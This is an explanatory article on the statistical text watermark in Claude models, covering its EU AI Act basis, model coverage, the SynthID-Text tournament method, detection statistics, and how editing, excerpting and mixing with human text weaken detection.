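# Claude's text watermark: whether it survives editing, who can check for it, and whether it identifies the user

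## What did Anthropic announce, and which Claude text carries the watermark?

Claude's text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of text from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Readers cannot see the pattern, but software with a secret key can test for it and estimate how likely it is that Claude produced or reworked the text. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 and released the first models that use it on 1 September. By early December, every Claude model on Anthropic's public list was producing watermarked text.

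Anthropic wrote in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that light edits probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. Between those two cases, whether the watermark survives depends on how much of Claude's wording is left and how long the text is.

As of early December 2026, only organisations that Anthropic approves, such as regulators, newsrooms and research groups, can use the watermark detector. Individual readers cannot, and neither can the person who asked Claude for the text.

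Anthropic says the watermark does not identify the user, and that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about a person, an organisation or a chat. The method as Anthropic describes it is consistent with that claim. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of how it runs the system because, as Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes, Anthropic has not published its exact production settings.

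### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance and would give the sentence much the same meaning, and the software ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them.

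A text watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software combines a secret value (the key) with the few tokens just before the gap (the context tokens) and uses the result to make the draw. Claude may still choose "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. Anthropic says the method never pushes Claude towards a word it would not have considered anyway, and gives the synonym "nubilous" as an example. The software adds nothing to the text, not even hidden characters, so the pattern remains when somebody copies and pastes the words.

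Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to everyone at the table, but anyone who has a record of the moves and knows pi can later work out that the players probably used it. The detector is a program that checks text in a similar way, using the key to measure how well the sequence of words fits the pattern. A longer text gives it more evidence.

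The watermark depends on Claude having a choice of words, and some writing offers little choice. For example, the only correct word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry the watermark. Computer code also offers little choice, since replacing one term with another may break the program, although the comments written alongside it allow more freedom. An essay from Claude will therefore carry a denser watermark than a list of facts of the same length.

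It also matters how much of the wording is Claude's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned on 12 August that press offices could put an AI signature on their own releases just by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The warning is right for translation, because Claude chooses every word of the new version, but weaker for proofreading. Anthropic replied two days later that a lightly corrected text still consists almost entirely of the person's own words, and that there may be too few corrections for the detector to register.

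Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to Every, Google has marked text from its Gemini models with SynthID since 2024. Neither company's detector can detect the other's watermark. Anthropic's key can only give evidence about whether a text came from Claude, and a check with that key can't distinguish text from Gemini or any other model from unmarked text.

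### Content Credentials and style-based detectors

The August announcement also covered Content Credentials, a second kind of mark that is easy to confuse with the watermark because Anthropic introduced them together. When Claude produces a file of a supported type, such as a PNG or JPEG image, the software adds a cryptographically signed note to the file's metadata showing that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use to record where an image came from.

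A Content Credential is metadata attached to a file, and it doesn't change the content. Anyone can read it with a C2PA-aware tool, and Anthropic offers a free checker. Taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove it. The text watermark is part of the wording and survives copying, but nobody can read it without the key. A paragraph copied from a chat has no file to hold a Content Credential, so the watermark is the only mark it can carry.

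Style-based detectors don't check for the watermark. Pangram, the example Anthropic gives, is software from an outside company that has no access to Anthropic's key. It estimates whether AI wrote a text by looking for constructions and words that AI models overuse, such as "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. It can therefore assess text from any model, including text that Claude wrote long before the watermark existed, but it may also flag text by a person who happens to write the same way. A Pangram result is not evidence that a text has or lacks the watermark, so anyone who reports that "a detector" flagged a text should say which kind it was.

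### The announcement and the law behind it

Anthropic first set out its plan on a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, published around 10 August 2026. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) followed early on the morning of 11 August. On the help page, Anthropic committed to marking the output of every model it launched in the EU on or after 2 August, and to adding marks to older models later. The page gave little detail on how the watermark worked, which Anthropic explained in its 14 August post, the one with the weather sentence and the digits of pi. At that point no model on the market carried the watermark, and the post referred to "future Claude models".

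On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which TechSpot called the first new Claude models with the watermark. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and only Fable 5.1 went on general release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reported that the output of both models carried the watermark and that the detector was in "private preview", Anthropic's term for access limited to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for that day confirm that text from both models is watermarked and state that developers don't need to change their software.

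Anthropic is watermarking text because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form so that software can recognise it as artificial. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* notes that the duty applies where marking is technically feasible. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

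In July 2026 Anthropic had also signed the EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which providers may sign to show that they comply with Article 50(2). The code has around 190 signatories, including several other large AI developers, so other models will also have a watermark of this kind.

Telling readers that AI wrote something is a separate obligation. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, says the Act's disclosure duty for text generally applies only when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text went through genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone with ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. A company can therefore circulate watermarked text internally without having to disclose that AI wrote it.

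The law gave AI systems already on the market before 2 August a transition period until 2 December 2026. The "older models" covered by this period included recent releases such as Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, nine days before the August cutoff.

### Which models and products carry it

Anthropic added its text watermark to older models during the autumn. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November record the addition of Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. On 10 November, the model list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still showed some of the oldest models without the watermark. By 3 December, the day after the deadline, every model on the list had it on Anthropic's own products.

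| Claude models | Text watermark, 10 November | Text watermark, 3 December | May be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1, 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5; Sonnet 5, 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | No such warning |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as in November |
| Opus 4.5, 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
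| Opus 3 | Not on the list | Yes, but apparently not through cloud partners | Yes |

"Own products" means the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, the work assistant Claude Cowork, Claude Tag (which runs inside the messaging service Slack), and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so it doesn't matter which product someone uses. Another company's app that calls a marked model through the API also produces marked text, and its users may not know that it uses Claude.

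Many businesses use Claude through a cloud provider. Text from the listed models also carries the watermark on Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, apparently except for Opus 3. Content Credentials are more limited on these platforms because they depend on whether the platform offers Claude's file-making features.

Whether a text carries the watermark depends on when it was written as well as which model wrote it, because adding the watermark to a model doesn't mark text it has already produced. A report that Opus 4.6 drafted in October most likely has no watermark, while the same request in December would produce marked text. Claude's writing from before September 2026 almost certainly has none, whichever model wrote it.

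### The exception for changed sampling settings

Anthropic warns that text from six older models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6) may not reliably carry the watermark when temperature, top_p or top_k differs from its default value. Developers can include these settings in a request to control how the model picks the next token. Temperature changes how strongly the model favors likely tokens, top_k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share.

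A low temperature would cause trouble because it leaves the key fewer real choices between tokens. The glossary entry *Temperature, Top-K, Top-P* explains that values below 1 make the distribution more peaked, so the most likely token is picked more often. Close to zero, it is picked nearly every time. But the warning covers any non-default value, and a higher temperature gives the model more freedom, so a shortage of choices can't be the whole explanation.

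In November the warning applied only to Sonnet 4.6. The other five models now listed apparently had no text watermark in early November, and the warning was extended to them when the watermark was, so the longer list is not evidence that the watermark got worse. The warning may already matter little for Sonnet 4.5, since Anthropic had scheduled that model's retirement from its API for 30 November.

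People who use the Claude apps do not set these values, so the gap affects developers. Still, it means that unedited text from a marked model can lack a reliable watermark. The newer models probably avoid this problem because Anthropic has been removing the settings. A request to Haiku 5.5 that includes temperature, top_p or top_k can return an error, and in August the company removed all three from the message functions of its Python library.

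## How does the detector find a pattern that readers cannot see?

The detector repeats part of the calculation that picked the words. At each position in a text, it uses the key and the context tokens to work out which tokens were favoured, then checks whether the token there is one of them. In text written without the key, favoured tokens turn up about half the time. In watermarked text they turn up more often, and over a few hundred tokens the difference can become too large to explain by chance.

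Detection does not require running Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that introduced SynthID-Text, explains that the detector needs only the text split into tokens, the key, and the rule for combining the key with the context tokens. It does not use the prompt or the probabilities the model gave to each word. Anthropic has not said how its version differs from the published method, so the paper is the best available guide to how Claude's detector works.

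### Aaronson's proposal

In his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given while he was on leave at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed using a pseudorandom function for the draw. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can reproduce it exactly.

In the simplest case, several tokens are equally likely and the software picks the one the function gives the highest value. A reader sees an ordinary random choice, but the key holder can add up the values over the whole text and find that the total is suspiciously large. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype. He could also prove an upper limit on the number needed, which depended on how much freedom the model had in choosing tokens.

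When the tokens are not equally likely, the software has to account for their probabilities. According to *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a university research group's blog, the function assigns each token a number u between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. This method picks each token exactly as often as an ordinary random draw would.

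SynthID-Text has the same overall design but picks each token through a tournament. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, this made the watermark easier to detect than Aaronson's in texts of the same length, and the advantage was greatest when the model had little freedom in choosing the next token.

### How the tournament picks a word

The software first turns the key and the context tokens into a seed, a large number. The same key and context always give the same seed, but changing a single token gives an unrelated seed. Dathathri and colleagues used the four most recent tokens as context. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and", the context would be roughly "today was cold and".

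The software uses the seed to calculate a set of scores for each candidate token, one for every layer (round) of the tournament. Each score, which the paper calls a g-value, is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The scores don't depend on how well a word fits the sentence, so "sugary" could score 1 in every layer.

"Sugary" still has almost no chance of winning, because the software draws the competitors from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely word enters several times and an absurd one hardly ever enters at all. A three-layer tournament has eight places. Suppose the draw and the scores come out like this:

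| Candidate | Times drawn | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score | Layer 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software pairs the eight candidates at random, and the one with the higher layer 1 score wins each pair. It settles ties at random. If one pair is "overcast" against itself, two are "overcast" against "grey" and one is "overcast" against "windy", the winners could be "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". These four are paired again and compared on their layer 2 scores, and "overcast" beats one "grey" while "windy" beats the other. "Overcast" then beats "windy" on its layer 3 score, so the model writes "overcast".

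The winning word scored 0, 1 and 1. Half of all words would score at least two 1s out of three by luck, so this result proves nothing by itself. The evidence comes from repeating the process at every token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. Run literally, a tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for each token, but the software can calculate the winner's odds directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for a single layer:

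new probability = old probability × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's score in that layer, and r is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. The software applies the rule once per layer and then draws one token from the final probabilities. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, using 30 layers raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of about 0.6%.

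### Why readers notice nothing

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 72% chance and "grey" a 28% chance, and the tournament has one layer with two candidates. The seed can score the two words in four equally likely ways:

- If both score 0 or both score 1 (two of the four cases), the tournament changes nothing and "overcast" keeps its 72% chance.
- If only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", which gives it a 92% chance.
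- If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which gives it a 52% chance.

The average of 72, 72, 92 and 52 is 72, so over many different contexts "overcast" appears exactly as often as it would have without a watermark. Only someone with the key can tell whether the watermark raised the odds of "overcast" at a given position, lowered them or left them unchanged.

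The averages balance only when each match has two competitors. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two, which leaves a stronger watermark but changes the model's odds and somewhat lowers text quality. Google uses the two-competitor version in Gemini. Anthropic's statement that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness suggests that Claude uses it too, although the company hasn't said so outright.

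The same four context tokens always give the same seed, so the watermark would favor the same next word each time a phrase recurred, and the text could fall into a loop. The published method avoids this by skipping the watermark whenever a context has already occurred in the same response. Separate answers to the same prompt may still be more alike than they would be without the watermark.

Google tested whether users noticed any difference by comparing about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

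### Measuring the surplus

To check a text, the detector splits it into tokens and moves along it, recomputing the seed at each position and looking up the scores of the token that is actually there. With a four-token context it has to skip the first four tokens, because it doesn't have the words that came before them. The simplest final score is the average of everything it finds:

score = sum of all g-values ÷ (number of tokens × number of layers)

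For text written without the key, each g-value is effectively a coin flip, so the average should be close to 0.5. How far the average for watermarked text rises above 0.5 depends on how often the competitors in a match are different words. With one layer and two candidates, let c be the chance that both draws produce the same word. In the example above, c is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6.

When both candidates are the same word, there is no contest, and the winner's score is 0 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. When they are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0. That happens one time in four, so the average is 0.75. Putting the two cases together:

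expected score = 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − c)

*On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) derives the same result for each layer of a longer tournament, written as (3 − c)/4. With c = 0.6, the expected score is 0.60, so about six words in ten score 1, compared with five by chance.

How convincing a score of 0.60 is depends on the length of the text. An unwatermarked text of 400 tokens scores like the average of 400 coin flips, which has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400, or 0.025. A score of 0.60 is therefore 4.0 standard deviations above chance, and an unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 30,000 tries. With 200 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.035, so the same score is only 2.8 standard deviations above chance and would occur about once in 400 tries. For a given score, doubling the length increases the number of standard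 deviations above chance by a factor of only about 1.4.

The detector also needs a threshold score above which it reports a watermark. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.558 for texts of 400 tokens and 0.582 for texts of 200. The scores of watermarked texts vary around 0.60, so some fall below the threshold. In this idealised example, the detector would catch about 96% of watermarked texts with 400 tokens, 70% of those with 200, and fewer than 20% of those with 50.

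### Why facts and code carry so little signal

The formula also shows why some long passages are hard to detect. As the next word becomes more predictable, c approaches 1 and the expected score falls towards 0.5. The table uses the same one-layer tournament, with two possible words at every position.

| Chance of each word | c | Expected score | Standard deviations above chance, 400 tokens | Tokens needed to reach 4.0 |
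|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.625 | 5.0 | 256 |
| 72% / 28% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 89% / 11% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.90 | 0.525 | 1.0 | 6,400 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 0.505 | 0.2 | 160,000 |

The word "Mathematica" in Anthropic's Newton example belongs in the bottom row, or below it. Nearly every candidate the software draws will be "Mathematica", so it wins whatever its scores are, and the scores the detector later looks up are random. Anthropic says the watermark also isn't applied after "2 + 2 =". In the published method this happens automatically, since a tournament between identical words has no effect. Anthropic may also have a separate rule that switches the watermark off when one word is nearly certain, but it hasn't said.

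Forced words also weaken the evidence from the words around them. If half the tokens in a 400-token passage are free choices with c = 0.6 and the other half are forced, the expected score is 0.55, which is 2.0 standard deviations above chance. The 200 free tokens alone would have been 2.8 standard deviations above chance. The detector can't leave out the forced tokens because it has no access to how certain the model was at each position. A factual summary can therefore be harder to detect than a shorter piece of free prose.

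Code has the same problem. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open version of SynthID-Text and found that detection on code was close to chance.

Detection depends on the model that writes the text as well as on the subject. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. They tested detection on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Claude models are almost certainly much larger, so Claude's c could well be higher on the same prompts, and detection may work less well on its text than in the published results.

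### More layers, more evidence per token

Each layer gives the detector a separate score for each token, so the published system, which uses multiple layers, can work with shorter texts than the one-layer example suggests.

Adding a second layer to the 72/28 example makes the watermark much easier to detect. The first layer makes the two words' probabilities more unequal on average, so the second layer has less influence over the choice and its expected score is 0.59 instead of 0.60. But the detector now has 800 scores from 400 tokens, and their expected average of 0.595 is 5.4 standard deviations above chance, up from 4.0 with one layer. With 200 tokens, two layers give 3.8 standard deviations, almost as many as one layer gives with 400.

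Each added layer helps less than the one before, because the earlier layers have already narrowed the choice of words. Once every remaining entry in the tournament is the same word, later layers add only random noise.

Omidi and colleagues measured how the number of layers affects detection, using 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each and a false positive rate of 1%. When Gemma 7B wrote the text and the detector used the plain average, the detection rate was 4% with one layer and 88% with 28 layers. The formula with c = 0.6 gives a detection rate above one third for one layer, so Gemma's choices were probably much more predictable than a 72/28 split.

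Beyond 28 layers the detection rate fell, and at 100 layers it was 1%, no better than flagging texts at random. Omidi and colleagues prove that the plain average must eventually behave this way, because the extra coin flips obscure the signal from the early layers. But the formula suggests that the detector should still have caught roughly 30% of the texts at 100 layers, even if every layer after the 28th had been pure noise, so something else, perhaps in the implementation, probably contributed to the drop.

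The same paper proves that, when scores are either 0 or 1, the plain average works best if both are equally likely. If most tokens scored 1, or most scored 0, more matches would end in ties and the tournament would influence fewer choices.

### Averages and Bayesian scores

One remedy for the noise is to give later layers less weight. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the weighted average that DeepMind proposed for this purpose. The weighting may not make much difference in practice, since *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighted average performs much like the plain average, especially at high temperatures.

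DeepMind's other remedy is a Bayesian score, which compares how likely the observed scores would be with and without the watermark. In the one-layer example with c = 0.6, a watermarked token has a 60% chance of scoring 1, and an unwatermarked token has a 50% chance. Each 1 therefore multiplies the odds that the text is watermarked by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and each 0 multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). Together, 240 ones and 160 zeros multiply the odds by about 3,100. The detector combines this figure with a starting assumption about how common watermarked texts are and reports the probability that the text is watermarked.

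In a layer where the model has no freedom left, 1 and 0 are equally likely with or without the watermark. Both multipliers become 1, so the layer drops out of the calculation instead of adding noise. Consistent with this, Omidi and colleagues found that detection with the Bayesian score rises as layers are added and then levels off. The Bayesian score takes more computation than the plain average, but they consider it the better choice. Dathathri and colleagues also used it for most of their experiments.

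The drawback is that the detector has to learn the right multipliers from examples. Because c is unknown for the text being checked, developers train the detector on watermarked and unwatermarked writing, and its estimates can be wrong for other kinds of text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, reports that the Bayesian detector "degrades sharply" on unfamiliar text and needs retraining for each new setting. The paper's evaluation of SynthID-Text uses a weighted average instead.

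Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that this can also cause false accusations. They set the Bayesian detector's threshold on ordinary web text, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and then ran it on Python code without a watermark. With the average key, it flagged more than a third of the samples. The plain average is safer here because the operator can use probability to calculate how often unwatermarked text should reach a given score, without collecting samples. The calculation isn't perfect, since real writing contains repetition and some keys happen to favour common phrases. But even on the worst dataset, only about 5% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%.

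The Bayesian score extracts more evidence from each token when the text resembles its training samples, but the plain average's false positive rate is easier to predict. When a result could be used to accuse a student or a journalist, a predictable false positive rate seems more valuable to me than a few extra detections.

### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has released none of the settings that would let an outsider work out how sensitive Claude's detector is. As of 3 December, Anthropic's help page still promised more detailed technical guidance "as it becomes available". DeepMind's experiments show which settings matter:

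| Setting not published for Claude | DeepMind's usual choice | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of context tokens | 4 | With a longer context, seeds repeat less often, but each edit disturbs more scores |
| Number of layers | 30 | More layers give more evidence per token, up to a point |
| Scoring rule | Bayesian | Determines how well the detector copes with unfamiliar text |
| Threshold | The score that 1% of human-written texts exceed | A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more missed texts |
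| Treatment of repeated contexts | No watermark on a repeat within a response | Determines which tokens carry the watermark |

Anthropic also hasn't given a detection rate or a false positive rate for Claude's detector, at any text length or for any kind of writing. The 400-token example therefore shows how the evidence grows as a text gets longer, but readers can't use it to work out how long a text from Claude must be for the detector to identify it.

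Anthropic says that a check can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". This is a slight hint that the scoring rule is Bayesian, because a Bayesian score is such a probability. But people often describe other statistical tests that way too. Dao and colleagues suspect that deployed versions of SynthID-Text use the Bayesian detector and say they cannot confirm it.

Some watermark settings leave traces that outsiders can look for without the key. A given context always biases the choice of the next word in the same way, so a tester can give the model the same context many times and check whether its choices are skewed. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, had Claude models write a 40-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. The nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit, which should have had little effect on the choice of fruit.

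In September, before Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked, the share of answers naming its most common fruit varied by 12 percentage points across the nine numbers. In November, after it was listed, the same prompts produced a spread of 47 points. A large spread alone is weak evidence of a watermark, because an unwatermarked open model had shown a spread of 59 points in a similar test. The change within one model is much better evidence that Claude's word choices now depend on the preceding tokens, as the published method requires. Haiku 4.5 showed hardly any change after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, which remains unexplained.

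Desyatirikov also tried to measure the context length by shortening the number. The results suggest that Claude's watermark uses at most 14 context tokens, but only if the watermark caused the effect and Claude splits long numbers into tokens as the test assumed.

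## What does editing do to the signal?

Changing one word in a watermarked text spoils several scores, because the detector scores each token and also uses it as context for scoring the tokens that follow. Dathathri and colleagues used four context tokens in all their watermarking experiments, and with that setting, replacing one token spoils five scores.

Suppose Claude wrote "The weather today was cold and overcast, so we stayed inside", and somebody changes "cold" to "chilly". For simplicity, we'll count each word and the comma as one token. The person picked "chilly" without the key, so its score is a coin flip. Claude chose the next four tokens ("and", "overcast", the comma and "so"), but the detector now calculates their seeds from a context that includes "chilly". The new seeds give scores unrelated to the ones that decided the tournament, so these four scores are random too. From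 "we" onwards, the context no longer includes "chilly", so the scores are intact.

These spoiled scores pull the text's average back towards 0.5.

Adding or deleting a word does similar damage. It shifts every later word by one place, but the shift doesn't affect detection because the detector uses the tokens before each token, not its position in the text. As *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, the detector realigns after H tokens, where H is the number of context tokens.

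### How fast the signal fades

A score survives only if its own token and all H of its context tokens are unchanged. If an editor replaces a share p of the tokens at random, each token has a chance of 1 − p of escaping, so:

share of scores that survive = (1 − p)^(H + 1)

In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) derive this formula and check it against a simulated one-layer tournament. The simulation stayed within one percentage point of the formula when up to 45% of tokens were replaced.

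The table applies the formula, with H = 4, to the 400-token example, which scored 4.0 standard deviations above chance before editing. The detection rates assume a 1% false positive rate, which requires a score at least 2.3 standard deviations above chance.

| Tokens replaced | Scores that survive | Standard deviations above chance | Detection rate | Tokens needed to get back to 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
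| None | 100% | 4.0 | 96% | 400 |
| 5% | 77% | 3.1 | 78% | 670 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.4 | 51% | 1,150 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.9 | 8% | 7,100 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1 | 1% | 410,000 |

The last column rises steeply because the number of standard deviations grows only with the square root of the text's length. If editing leaves the signal at 59% of its strength, a text edited at the same rate has to be about 2.9 times as long (1/0.59²) to compensate. At 24%, it has to be about 18 times as long.

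A stronger watermark fades at the same rate. All the layers of a tournament share one seed, so an edit spoils all of a token's scores at once. A score that starts at 8.0 standard deviations falls to about 4.7 after 10% of the text is replaced and 1.9 after 25%.

Part of the loss occurs because the detector can't separate the spoiled scores from the intact ones. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an edited text as a mixture in which each token carries either signal or noise, and whoever checks the text sees only the mixture. If the detector could discard the spoiled scores after 10% replacement, the remaining 236 would still average 0.60, which is 3.1 standard deviations above chance instead of 2.4.

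Delbianco and colleagues warn that a provider who counts surviving tokens but ignores this dilution will overestimate by a factor of nearly two how much editing its watermark tolerates. In their simulation, where the signal per token was slightly weaker than in the example here, the detector could still catch 95% of 4,000-token texts with up to about 20% of the tokens changed. The mistaken calculation gives a limit of 36%.

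A different scoring rule might recover some of the lost signal. Li and colleagues prove that adding up scores is not the best way to detect Aaronson's watermark in heavily edited text, and they propose a test that compares the whole spread of scores with the spread expected by chance. This test would gain nothing with a single layer of zeros and ones, because the average score already determines the spread. It could help with 30 layers, but their proof doesn't cover SynthID-Text.

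The Bayesian score can also be wrong if the detector has learned only from unedited text. In the one-layer example, the multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 multiplied the odds of a watermark by about 3,100 for 400 unedited tokens. After 10% of the tokens are replaced, the same multipliers typically raise the odds only about fourfold. After 25% are replaced, they typically divide the odds by about 75, so the detector would count the text as evidence against Claude's involvement even though three-quarters of it is still Claude's.

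Delbianco and colleagues found a similar failure when they replaced 15% of the tokens and tested the texts with a procedure calibrated on unedited writing. It wrongly ruled out the watermark in between 80% and nearly 100% of watermarked texts, when the intended error rate was 10%. Calibrating the detector on edited samples as well should reduce the problem, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it does this.

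### Where real editing departs from the formula

The formula assumes that edits fall independently across the text. In practice, people often change neighbouring words together, which spoils fewer scores. Two replacements side by side spoil six scores, while two far apart spoil ten.

Li and colleagues show a ChatGPT sentence that a person corrected, for example by replacing "an invaluable conduit for discerning" with "a valuable tool for examining". If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, the corrected sentence has 42 tokens, 12 of them new. With four context tokens, 11 of the other 30 would keep an intact score. The formula gives about seven because it doesn't account for the corrections being clustered.

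The formula also assumes that replacement words score at chance, which is reasonable as long as the editor doesn't know the key. It is less safe to assume that edits hit strong and weak parts of the watermark equally. Words with good alternatives carry most of the signal, and people tend to replace those and rarely touch words that have none. The real loss is therefore probably somewhat larger than the formula predicts.

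The biggest unknown for Claude is H, which Anthropic hasn't published. If H were 1, replacing 10% of the tokens would leave 81% of the scores intact, and the 400-token example would score 3.2 standard deviations. If H were 14, the upper limit that Desyatirikov's test suggested, only 21% would remain intact and the example would fall to 0.8.

A provider has a reason to avoid the smallest possible H, because short contexts repeat more often and the published method skips the watermark when a context repeats. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, tested a related watermark with the same rule. It marked 87% of tokens when the context was two tokens long and 97% when it was four. The longer context made scattered edits much more damaging but made little difference to excerpts.

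### Copying, reformatting and excerpts

Copying and pasting leaves every score intact, and so does changing the font or the margins.

Reformatting weakens the signal if it changes the characters, because line breaks, asterisks and bullets are tokens too. Suppose someone turns a 400-token bulleted answer into plain paragraphs by deleting ten one-token bullets. The four tokens after each bullet lose their original context, and the signal falls from 4.0 to about 3.5 standard deviations.

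Anthropic doesn't discuss screenshots. They are less of a problem for the text watermark than for a Content Credential, because anyone who accurately types out the words reproduces the pattern.

An excerpt loses only its first four scores. Apart from that, its signal is weaker because there is less text. Half of the 400-token example is about 2.8 standard deviations above chance, and a quarter of it is about 2.0. Replacing half the tokens throughout the text does far more harm than cutting half of it, leaving the signal 0.1 standard deviations above chance. Anthropic says a watermark can be missed because a passage is very short, and notes that people may excerpt marked text.

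Reordering sentences also does fairly little damage to the signal. Aaronson said in 2022 that the signal in OpenAI's prototype would survive it. If each sentence has 20 tokens, the first four tokens of each lose their context and the other 16 keep it, so the 400-token example falls to about 3.2.

### Changing some of the words

Where the changes fall can matter more than how many there are. Suppose the 400-token text has four equal paragraphs and somebody rewrites all of one. That replaces 25% of the tokens but spoils only the 100 scores in that paragraph and the first four in the next. The text stays about 3.0 standard deviations above chance, compared with 0.9 when the same number of replacements is scattered. If the checker submits only the three untouched paragraphs, the figure rises to about 3.5.

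*Claude now watermarks its text* includes a toy simulation in which the signal falls in proportion to the share of tokens replaced. The post adds that the real decline will be "a bit steeper" because of the context tokens. That estimate is about right when someone rewrites a single block, but it greatly understates the loss from scattered changes. If scattered changes replace 25% of the tokens, a proportional decline would leave 75% of the signal, but the formula gives 24%.

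The formula best describes edits that swap scattered words for synonyms. Anthropic says light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, but doesn't specify how much editing counts as light. Correcting five separate words in the 400-token example removes 25 scores and lowers the signal only to about 3.75. Swapping one word in ten for a synonym leaves most of the scores intact, so Anthropic's statement still holds, but the detector would miss the weakened watermark about half the time.

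Short texts carry less signal, so editing can more easily make the watermark undetectable. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, replacing 10% of the tokens reduces the detection rate in the example from 70% to about 25%. Their simulation gives 24%, and they caution that a duty to watermark such texts does not guarantee that a detector will be able to recognise them.

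### Mixing Claude's text with human writing

Pasting a passage from Claude into a longer document leaves the passage almost intact, but the human text around it dilutes the average. Suppose a person pastes the 400-token example into an essay and writes the other 1,200 tokens. A check on the whole essay gives about 2.0 standard deviations, which is below the 1% threshold. A check on the passage alone still gives about 4.0. Anthropic lists mixing with other writing as one reason a watermark can be missed.

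Alternating Claude's sentences with human ones weakens the signal more than keeping Claude's text in one block, because Claude's words lose their original context wherever the author changes. With an equal amount of human text added to the 400 tokens, the signal is about 2.8 if Claude's text stays in one block and 2.3 if the two alternate in 20-token sentences.

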